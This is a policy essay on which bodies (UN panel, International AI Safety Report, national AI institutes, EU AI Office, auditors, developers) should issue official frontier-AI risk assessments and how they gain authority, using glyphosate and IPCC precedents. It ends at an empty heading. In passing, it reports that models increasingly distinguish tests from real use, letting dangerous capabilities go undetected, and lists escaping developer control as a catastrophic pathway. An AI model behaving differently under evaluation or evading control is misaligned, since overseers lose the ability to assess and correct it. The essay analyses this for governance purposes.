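# Who should issue official assessments of frontier AI risk, and how they gain authority

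## What an official risk assessment is and what gives one authority

An assessment of AI risk is a judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from AI systems are. It is official if a body issues it under a public mandate, licence or designation, or if a law or government tells others to use it. As of December 2026, several bodies could serve as the official assessor of the most capable AI systems, but none is accepted by everyone. A panel of 40 experts reports to the United Nations once a year. A second group of scientists, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, known until autumn 2026 as CAISI) test individual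 models. The European Union has an AI Office with legal powers and a scientific panel to advise it. The companies that train the systems publish findings about their own products. Six companies have also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These bodies have different mandates and see different evidence, and most of them cannot make anybody act on their findings.

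### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it trails the best systems by a year or less across a wide range of capability tests. The paper uses capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk. If OpenAI's GPT-5.6 matched the best models when it appeared in mid-2026, it leaves the category in mid-2027, so an assessor of frontier AI has to keep updating the list of systems it covers.

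In 2025, several developers tested whether their new models could help people make biological weapons. A test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves is an *evaluation*. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the developers could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. That conclusion is a *risk assessment*, a judgement about how large the danger may be. The companies then chose to release the models with additional safeguards. Deciding what to do about a risk is *risk management*.

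An *audit* is an outside check of a developer's claims, controls and practices against stated criteria. In the weapons case, an auditor might ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to build a weapon or only general microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this example in its guidance on outside assessments.

Other documents use these words differently, which can cause trouble when someone drafts a mandate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards and divides the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. "Analysis" means working out the likelihood and consequences of a harm. "Risk evaluation" means comparing the result with criteria set at the planning stage and deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which has little to do with running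 tests on a model. The line between assessing a risk and managing it falls between analysis and evaluation. Both international panels limit themselves to assessment. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the UN panel call for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

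### Two meanings of authority

An assessor's authority may mean its legal power to issue judgements that others must use, or it may mean that people believe the assessor. Haas (2018), in *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics*, discusses belief, and argues that the governance of highly technical matters such as climate change, finance and public health would fail without impartial advice, or at least without confidence in the grounds for it. A statute can create the legal power quickly, but it cannot make a foreign government or a sceptical engineer believe the findings.

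The US administration's 2026 decision to place export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, shows that a testing office can have technical expertise but little authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI, the US testing office, as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and reports that it seems to have tested one of the models days before the model went offline. Yet the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results seem to have had little influence on it. No law requires anyone in the federal government or at the companies to listen to the office.

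UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer credits it with more influence across its government. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from its American counterpart. The comparison is suggestive, though some of Transformer's account relies on unnamed sources, and the missing credit is weak evidence because the American office may have passed on findings that nobody published. UK AISI also has about six times as much money, by Transformer's figures. Because neither office can compel anybody, the gap in their influence has to come from something other than law.

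The EU AI Office has legal authority. The EU's AI Act lets it demand documents from a developer whether or not the developer respects its technical judgement.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

The usual account of why people use some expert findings and ignore others comes from research on the environment and development. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues argue that efforts to bring science into decisions are more likely to work when the information is salient (meaning relevant), credible and legitimate all at once. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), a working paper by many of the same researchers, defines these terms.

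*Relevance* means that the information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time for it. Farmers need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. An excellent yearly report on AI may still not help an official who has a week to respond to a new model.

*Credibility* is the degree to which users believe that an assessment is technically sound. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as who took part, how the work was done and whether the organisation has been right before. A new assessor has no track record, so its credibility depends on the first two.

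*Legitimacy* is the degree to which the people affected by an assessment accept that a proper body made it fairly and considered their interests and circumstances. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a stricter standard from political theory, under which a body must also justify its decisions with reasons that the people bound by them could accept. A balanced committee that kept its reasoning secret might meet the first definition but would not meet Rost's.

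Cash and colleagues argue that credibility, salience and legitimacy are each judged by particular audiences, so an assessor can be credible in London but not in Nairobi. They also find that a serious lack of any one often undoes the other two. In the 1990s the Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that interested the scientists who wrote it but were of little interest to its main intended readers, the governments that had signed the biodiversity convention. Those governments largely ignored it. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had concentrated on peer review and vetting participants, but in the panel's early years delegates from developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists were involved.

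The UN's AI panel seems designed to avoid that second problem. Its terms allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations. Even so, not every country accepts the panel. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, but the vote on its members in February 2026 was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The US vote is awkward for the panel because all six companies in the White House agreement are American.

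Steps that help with one quality can damage another. Involving decision-makers makes the work more relevant, but outsiders may then suspect that politics shaped the science. CAISSI is a current example. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026), cites two former officials who said the administration had asked the office to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the office's findings, while others think that being close to the president will bring it prominence and perhaps money, and they could both be right.

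This framework is good for finding out what is wrong with an assessor, but much less good for predicting whether a new one will succeed. It draws on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of eruption warnings. The 2002 paper covers water management, crop research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, but has no case in which the assessed party was a rich company holding most of the evidence. Cash and colleagues also say that each quality has a minimum level, but they don't say what it is.

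### The present and proposed issuers

Nine kinds of issuer exist or feature in proposals as of December 2026.

| Issuer | Who created it | What it assesses | What access it has | What follows from its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | UN General Assembly | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Existing research | Presentation to a yearly UN dialogue; no binding effect |
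| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Existing research, plus comments from developers | No binding effect and no policy recommendations |
| UK AISI | UK government | Individual frontier models | Models before release, by agreement | Developers may fix the faults; no regulatory power |
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department | Security-related capabilities and risks of models | Models before release, by agreement, some with safeguards off | No duty on anyone to act |
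| EU AI Office and scientific panel | European Commission; EU AI Act | General-purpose models and their systemic risks | Legal power to demand documents and access to models | Orders to correct faults; fines |
| Licensed verifiers | Private founders, under a government licence | Systems or developers, against the licence's criteria | Whatever the licence and contract provide | Whatever the licensing law attaches to a pass or a fail |
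| Hired auditors | Private firms and non-profits | Whether a developer's controls work | Whatever the developer's contract allows | Report to the developer and its board |
| Industry-funded body (proposed) | Developers, under a public regulator | Members' compliance with its rules | Whatever its rules require of members | Penalties for members, within limits that the regulator sets |
| Developers | The companies themselves | Their own models and safeguards | Everything the company has | The company's own decision on training and release |

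Among the public bodies, the two with the widest mandates work from existing research. The British and American offices see unreleased models only if developers agree, and only the EU AI Office can require access. Voluntary access can still be valuable. CAISI, under its old name, reported more than 40 evaluations and said that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards so that its staff can see what the models can do.

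Hired auditors have become more prominent because of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The six companies that signed it agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether their internal controls work, and to have an independent board committee receive the results. The commitment is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the six companies' audits might not be comparable.

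Some of these issuers share people. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and, with the journalist Maria Ressa, co-chairs the UN panel. UK AISI staff serve in the report's secretariat. Agreement between the report and the UN panel about a risk is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Why developers' own reports are not enough

A developer's risk report is obviously flawed as an official document because the company that wrote it makes money if the answer is "safe enough". Brundage and colleagues describe developers as competing on capability, speed and market position while deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. They point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They add that, even without a financial motive, close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out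 of their doubts.

In normal practice, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, a company's internal staff test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the same organisation assesses and manages the risk, a reader of the final report cannot tell whether the company based the release decision on its risk estimate or let the release date influence the estimate.

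Brundage and colleagues cite outside tests by UK AISI and CAISI that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. These examples show that internal testing misses some faults, though not how many. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that test AI models for developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations stand to gain from a bigger role for outside assessors. The argument about incentives still seems sound, and it also applies to auditors whom developers pay.

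Developers have information that nobody else can supply, including how they trained a model, how it works inside, how they divided their computing power, what their safety committees decided and which staff disagreed. Outsiders may be unable even to repeat a developer's test, because they need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum concedes that this is often difficult to arrange. Public information will probably become a poorer substitute, because companies may run some systems only internally and already withhold details about chemical and biological threats for fear of helping an attacker.

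The Forum, whose members are developers, reasonably concludes that outside assessments should complement internal ones. It also describes developers as choosing when to involve assessors and how deeply. That would be a poor arrangement for an official assessor, because the party with the conflict of interest would decide what the assessor sees. An official assessor needs the developer's information on terms the developer does not control, and should treat the developer's conclusions as evidence to check.

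Inside information has limits too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Rost argues that full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training logs does not solve this problem. The developer may know little more than the assessor about whether a model has a dangerous capability that tests missed.

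## Setting the question the assessor must answer

Before a government appoints an assessor, it has to decide what to ask. It might want to know what science has established about a class of AI risks, how dangerous one model is, or whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. These questions need different evidence, and an assessor equipped for one may be little use for another.

### Three products

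A *report on the state of the science*, like those of the two international panels, requires published research and experts to review it, but not access to unreleased models or company records. Legislators can use it to decide which risks deserve a law, and ministries can use it to plan research or prepare for emergencies. It is a poor guide to whether a particular model should go on sale, because several new models will appear between yearly reports. Leading labs release models about two months apart on average, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

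A *judgement on one model* requires access to the model. Before release, the assessor needs time to test it with safeguards on and off, and must know who will get it and what tools it will have. After release, the assessor can add incident reports and evidence of how people use it. The judgement can inform decisions to release, restrict or withdraw the model, or a government department's decision to buy it. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version, purpose and operating environment, and require a new review when the developer updates the model.

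A *judgement on safeguards* is about the developer as much as the model. The evidence includes the company's written rules, security controls and incident records, interviews with staff, and attempts to defeat the safeguards. A regulator can use the result to order improvements, and an insurer can use it to price cover. The judgement covers both whether a developer complies with its own safety framework and whether that framework is adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a US proposal of June 2026 under which outside verifiers would check both. A developer could comply perfectly with a weak framework, so a mandate should require a separate answer to each question.

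The standard of evidence also changes with the decision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests that enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rough estimates may be enough to decide which safeguards to work on first.

### Separating the assessment from the decision

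The usual rule for dividing this work comes from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council that became known as the Red Book. American agencies were then in bitter disputes over suspected carcinogens such as formaldehyde, and critics suspected the agencies of fitting the science to decisions they had already made.

The Red Book divides risk assessment into four steps. *Hazard identification* establishes whether a substance can cause a harm. *Dose-response assessment* works out how the chance of harm changes with the amount. *Exposure assessment* estimates how much of the substance people encounter. *Risk characterisation* combines these into an estimate of the expected harm in a population. Risk management comes afterwards, when officials weigh that estimate against costs, legal duties and public opinion.

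Separating the risk assessment from the policy decision makes it harder for an official who wants a particular decision to adjust the risk estimate to fit. It also lets outsiders see whether they disagree with the science or with the policy. The Red Book recommended that agencies publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate. But it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, because assessors who lose contact with decision-makers may answer questions that don't matter for the decision.

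Critics object that the assessment involves value judgments anyway. Somebody has to decide which harms to count and how much evidence is enough. An estimate of deaths, for example, leaves out illness and lost livelihoods. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the evidence required depends on how bad a mistake would be, so a manufacturer should demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that belt buckles are free of defects.

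The Red Book concedes much of this, listing dozens of points where the data are insufficient and an assessor has to choose an assumption, such as whether benign tumours count as evidence of cancer. It recommends that agencies write guidelines for these choices in advance. That still seems right, and the public authority should make as many of the value choices as it can in the mandate, where people can see and argue about them.

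### How glyphosate received two official verdicts

Glyphosate is the original active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

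The two agencies had different tasks. A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, while *risk* is the chance that it will at a given level of exposure. In a Q&A on its finding, IARC (2015) explains that its classification indicates the strength of the evidence that glyphosate can cause cancer. A person's chance of getting cancer depends on exposure and on how strong the effect is. "Probably" therefore describes the agency's confidence, not a gardener's chance of getting cancer. EFSA's *Glyphosate* (2015) describes a review for regulators, which also proposed a safe daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The European Commission then decided whether to keep the substance on the market, much as the Red Book recommends.

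The distinction between hazard and risk doesn't explain the whole disagreement, however. EFSA also assessed the hazard and concluded that glyphosate is "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans", as quoted by NIAB, a British crop research organisation. According to BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, the European Chemicals Agency is responsible for the EU's legally binding hazard classifications. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the agency declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2022 and stood by its decision after reviewing a new study.

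The two agencies also used different evidence. IARC used only public material so that independent scientists could review it. EFSA also used studies that manufacturers had submitted. It gave more weight to tests of glyphosate alone than to tests of commercial mixtures, which contain other chemicals. EFSA attributes the different verdicts mainly to the distinction between glyphosate and the mixtures. IARC rejects that explanation because it found strong evidence that pure glyphosate damages DNA.

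EFSA and IARC also read some of the same animal studies differently. EFSA's reviewers found no significant increase in tumours in nine long-term rat studies, while IARC saw significant effects in two. EFSA distrusted tumours at high doses because general poisoning could have caused them. IARC replied that cancers had appeared in mice without signs of poisoning. This is the kind of judgement the Red Book describes, and a clearer definition of hazard would not have settled the disagreement.

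IARC has no power to ban or label anything, but its classification of glyphosate led to more than 100,000 lawsuits in the United States, according to KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026). Many plaintiffs argued that Monsanto should have warned them about cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had consistently found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer and had approved labels without a warning.

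On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the majority treated the EPA-approved label as a federal requirement that state law could not add to. The dissenters thought the relevant requirement was the federal ban on misleading labels, and that the EPA's approval does not settle whether a label complies with it. The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

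The litigation has not quite ended. On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion, which opponents could still appeal, according to Lieb's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* (2026). Monsanto won the first trial after the Supreme Court's ruling, and the EPA is updating its own assessment, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026). The European Commission relied on EFSA and in 2023 renewed glyphosate's approval until 2033. The EU's General Court rejected a campaign group's challenge on 4 November 2026, according to European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?*.

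An AI mandate should require the assessor to state the question in the wording of each answer, because courts, newspapers and rival agencies will repeat a phrase like "probably carcinogenic" without its definitions.

### Hazard and risk in AI

A capability test is closest to hazard identification. A model that solves hard problems in virology might be able to help an attacker. The expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, what else they would need, and how well safeguards and public defences work. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk and argue that capability tests do not measure how likely or severe the resulting harm would be.

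AI assessors also lack an equivalent of the rat study. The catastrophes that worry them most have not happened, so they cannot check their estimates against outcomes. An assessor with only test results should therefore report a finding about hazard and label it as one. If a government wants a risk estimate, it has to give the assessor access to other evidence, such as intelligence about attackers.

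### What counts as catastrophic, and how much is acceptable

Legislators have begun to choose the harms themselves. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident and through one of the pathways the bill names. A model might give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available. It might carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

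The table compares this definition with other US measures. Jackson and colleagues summarise the California and New York laws, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the Connecticut, Ohio and Anthropic texts.

| Measure | Harms it covers | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law) | Harm to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Developers define and publish thresholds |
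| New York RAISE Act (law) | Severe harms, such as AI-assisted bioweapons and automated crime | Developers, in frameworks they disclose |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, by named pathways | Developers set thresholds; a Commerce Department official sets minimum rules |
| Anthropic's draft bill (proposal) | 50 or more deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, cyberattack or loss of control | Government acts only if an evaluation finds the risk "imminent" |
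| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | Whatever harms the state's standards include | The state |
| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Whatever risks the verifier chooses | The verifier proposes its own methods |

The FRONTIER Act's definition includes precise numbers but no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so two competent assessors could agree on the odds of a disaster and still disagree about whether the definition applies. The single-incident rule could also exclude large losses. If a model helped criminals steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses would reach $2 billion, but they might not count if each theft was a separate incident.

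"Imminent" is even harder to apply. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this excludes very little, because a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. In ordinary speech, an imminent disaster is one about to happen. An assessor using that meaning would need to know about attackers' plans, and would have to clear a model that could help build a weapon in two years' time. The choice of meaning matters most in Anthropic's draft, where a finding of imminence is the condition for government action. A mandate should replace the word with a specific timeframe, such as 12 months.

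The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptability also mixes risk assessment with risk management, which the Red Book distinguishes. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Licensed private verifiers would judge whether the largest developers meet that standard, so they would have to decide how much medical progress or economic growth justifies a given chance of mass death. An expert in biosecurity has no special authority to make that tradeoff, and an elected government should set the limit before the verifier starts work.

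### Whether to include commoner harms

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures concentrate on catastrophe. They argue that this puts an agenda set by developers ahead of harms that are already more common but fall well below the thresholds. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need to know how systems perform in their own work. For example, the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening would need outside verification. They are right that there is a gap, although two of the paper's authors organise a project that develops tests of this kind and so have some stake in a wider mandate.

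The case for a narrow mandate is that an assessor is more likely to carry it out well. Testing a model for weapons knowledge and testing a hiring system for unfairness require different staff, and employers hold much of the evidence about hiring. Catastrophic risk alone is more work than specialists can manage. Jackson and colleagues report that possible scenarios are still only partly covered in cybersecurity, one of the better understood fields, and that workshop participants doubted whether risk modellers had the resources to keep up.

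A narrow assessment can still mislead. Jackson and colleagues warn that modellers who study only some scenarios may underestimate the total risk. For example, an assessor may find no catastrophic risk from bioweapons in a model that is dangerous in other ways.

The best arrangement is probably several assessors with narrow mandates, including some for everyday harms in fields such as employment and health. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which risks and uses need independent evaluation. This would stop assessors from choosing only the questions they like. Lawmakers should also publish a list of what each assessor covers. Otherwise, each may assume that another is handling the everyday harms.

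### Model mandates

The schedules in these mandates are lists that the government or legislature writes, and the time limits are only suggestions.

For a report on the state of the science:

> Each year, the Panel shall report what public evidence establishes about the risks in Schedule A from general-purpose AI systems. For each risk, it shall state separately whether AI systems can cause the harm, how likely and severe the harm is over the next 12 months, and what remains unknown. It shall list important harms that it did not examine. The Panel shall not judge individual products, decide what level of risk is acceptable or recommend policies.

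For a judgement on one model:

> Within 30 days of receiving full access, the Institute shall report what the named version of the model can do to cause or assist the harms in Schedule A. It shall then estimate how much releasing the model with its planned tools and safeguards would raise the likelihood of each harm over 12 months. The Institute shall state whether each estimate is above or below the limit in Schedule B, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. The finding lapses if the developer materially changes the model, its tools or its safeguards. The Minister decides whether to restrict release.

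For a judgement on safeguards:

> Every six months, the Verifier shall report whether the developer has followed its published safety framework. It shall report separately whether following that framework would keep each risk in Schedule A below the limit in Schedule B. The Verifier shall inspect records, interview staff it chooses and try to defeat the safeguards. If the developer withholds necessary evidence, the Verifier shall report that it could not reach a finding, and the Regulator shall not treat that result as a pass. The Verifier shall not weigh the model's benefits against its risks. The Regulator decides what the developer must change.

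## Choosing the issuer: scientific panels appointed by governments

A report on the state of the science needs experts who can weigh published research and governments willing to treat the result as common ground. Governments have usually tried to get both by appointing a panel. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies founded in 1988. Two bodies now do similar work for AI, but both give governments far less control over the text than the IPCC does.

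### How the IPCC works

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its 195 member governments elect a bureau of scientists, agree on the outline of each report, and nominate scientists to write it. The bureau chooses the authors, who write long chapters. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to answer every comment.

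Governments have the most influence at the end of the process, when their delegates and the lead authors go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Each sentence needs consensus, so one determined delegation can delay everyone. The authors can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. The governments then accept the chapters without editing them line by line.

A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign academics. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, credit strong political support with helping countries put the findings directly into their policies. They also think the process of reaching agreement is valuable in itself, because the officials involved later work on other negotiations and domestic policy.

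The approval sessions change the text. In Madrid in 1995, the scientists' draft described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after long argument the delegates settled on "discernible". The weaker word was probably a worthwhile concession, because oil exporters had now endorsed the finding that people were affecting the climate.

A 2014 session in Berlin is harder to defend. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates would approve the corresponding part of the summary only after almost 75% of its text was removed. Delegates also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. Pouget and colleagues mention a broader accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic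 predictions for the sake of political compromise. Two episodes cannot establish that, but they show that delegates cut most where a finding affects their own negotiating position.

The other drawback is that the whole process typically takes five to seven years. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for five years, the length would grow at least 380-fold between one assessment and the next. An AI panel could use the IPCC's approval procedure for slow-moving subjects such as effects on employment, but a report on frontier AI would be out of date before the delegates finished approving it.

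### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 Bletchley summit, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Bengio, as chair, has far more power than anyone at the IPCC. The rules for the first edition, published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. The chair seeks consensus among the members and makes the decision if they can't agree. A member who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

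Ireland's representative used that right in the interim version to record a concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". At the IPCC, the same objection could have led to a day of redrafting. Here it was recorded in a brief note of dissent, so readers can see both the finding and who objected to it.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the advisory panel's role as "technical feedback only". A team of more than 30 people wrote the text. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the advisory panel reviewed a later one. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so neither companies nor governments could insist on changes.

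The report has also had trouble keeping up with AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly edition could not capture the pace of change, and they began to publish shorter Key Updates. The second, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, it found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that nobody could be sure how well they worked.

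Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN each nominated someone to the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, which had backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

Even for the 29 countries, backing the report means less than backing an IPCC report would. Their nominees advise the chair and, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel, promote the findings at home. But Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A minister in one of those countries can therefore praise the report and later ignore it without contradicting anything the country has signed.

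The report still depends heavily on one government. UK AISI supplies most of the named secretariat staff, and a smaller group comes from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The British Crown owns the copyright. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable long-term international home for it. The 2026 edition came out under the same arrangement.

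### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 through Resolution A/RES/79/325, which limits the 40 members to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The members produce a yearly report and can add shorter thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

Governments have little control over the panel after choosing its members, and none of them approves the text of its reports. The UN Secretary-General runs an open call with published criteria, considers nominations from member states and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years. UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

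Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates for the first panel: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office. The General Assembly approved the resulting list by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report represents "a broad consensus", and members don't have to endorse every point. The first full report is due in 2027. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference that year or during the session that begins then, so governments may have only one full report by which to judge the panel.

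The preliminary report, produced in three months, covers topics from crop forecasts and African languages to child safety and loss of control. Its findings on frontier AI are short and mostly rely on other people's reviews. Its reference list includes the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* twice, under separate numbers. The range of topics is useful to a government that mainly wants to know whether AI will help its clinics, but a regulator of frontier developers will learn more from the narrower *International AI Safety Report*.

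The resolution confines the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to non-military AI, so the panel treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain. The mandate covers a lone attacker who gets help from a model, but presumably not a state weapons programme using the same model. The evidence is harder to separate, because a single test of a model's pathogen knowledge is relevant to both.

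The resolution also gives the panel no power to demand documents, test results or access to models. As a result, the panel says, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures, and assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Funding has been less of a problem so far, though it is not secure. The resolution directs the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, funded or otherwise supported the preliminary report.

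### The American objections

The US representative asked for the recorded vote in February and told the General Assembly the panel was "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

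The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission, as saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Lovelace also objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. His administration nevertheless set up a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits that month, so the objection is to the UN as the forum more than to discussing AI.

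Critics are wrong to say that the UN panel regulates AI, because its terms give it no power to order anyone to do anything. But its preliminary report gives them some grounds for complaint. In it, the panel calls a UN platform "one promising option" for hosting talks between developers, governments and scientists, and suggests that a global fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General may help finance AI in poorer countries. These passages fit poorly in a report that is supposed to be non-prescriptive. The panel should leave it to others to recommend the UN if it wants Americans to read its reports.

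Authoritarian influence is a reasonable concern. The panel has two members from China, one from Russia and two from the United States. Ukraine supports the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. All 40 members have promised not to take instructions from any government, though that is hard to check. Still, three members out of 40 cannot dictate the text, whereas under the IPCC's rules the governments of China and Russia could each have blocked any line of the summary. The American objection is therefore a stronger argument against line-by-line approval than against the panel the UN created.

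The United Kingdom, which voted for the appointments, gave some support to the complaint about transparency. It urged the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The preliminary report's account of its process gives the dates and the number of meetings but doesn't explain how the members settled disagreements. The panel could easily fix this, and should do so before the 2027 report.

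### Two tracks, as proposed and as built

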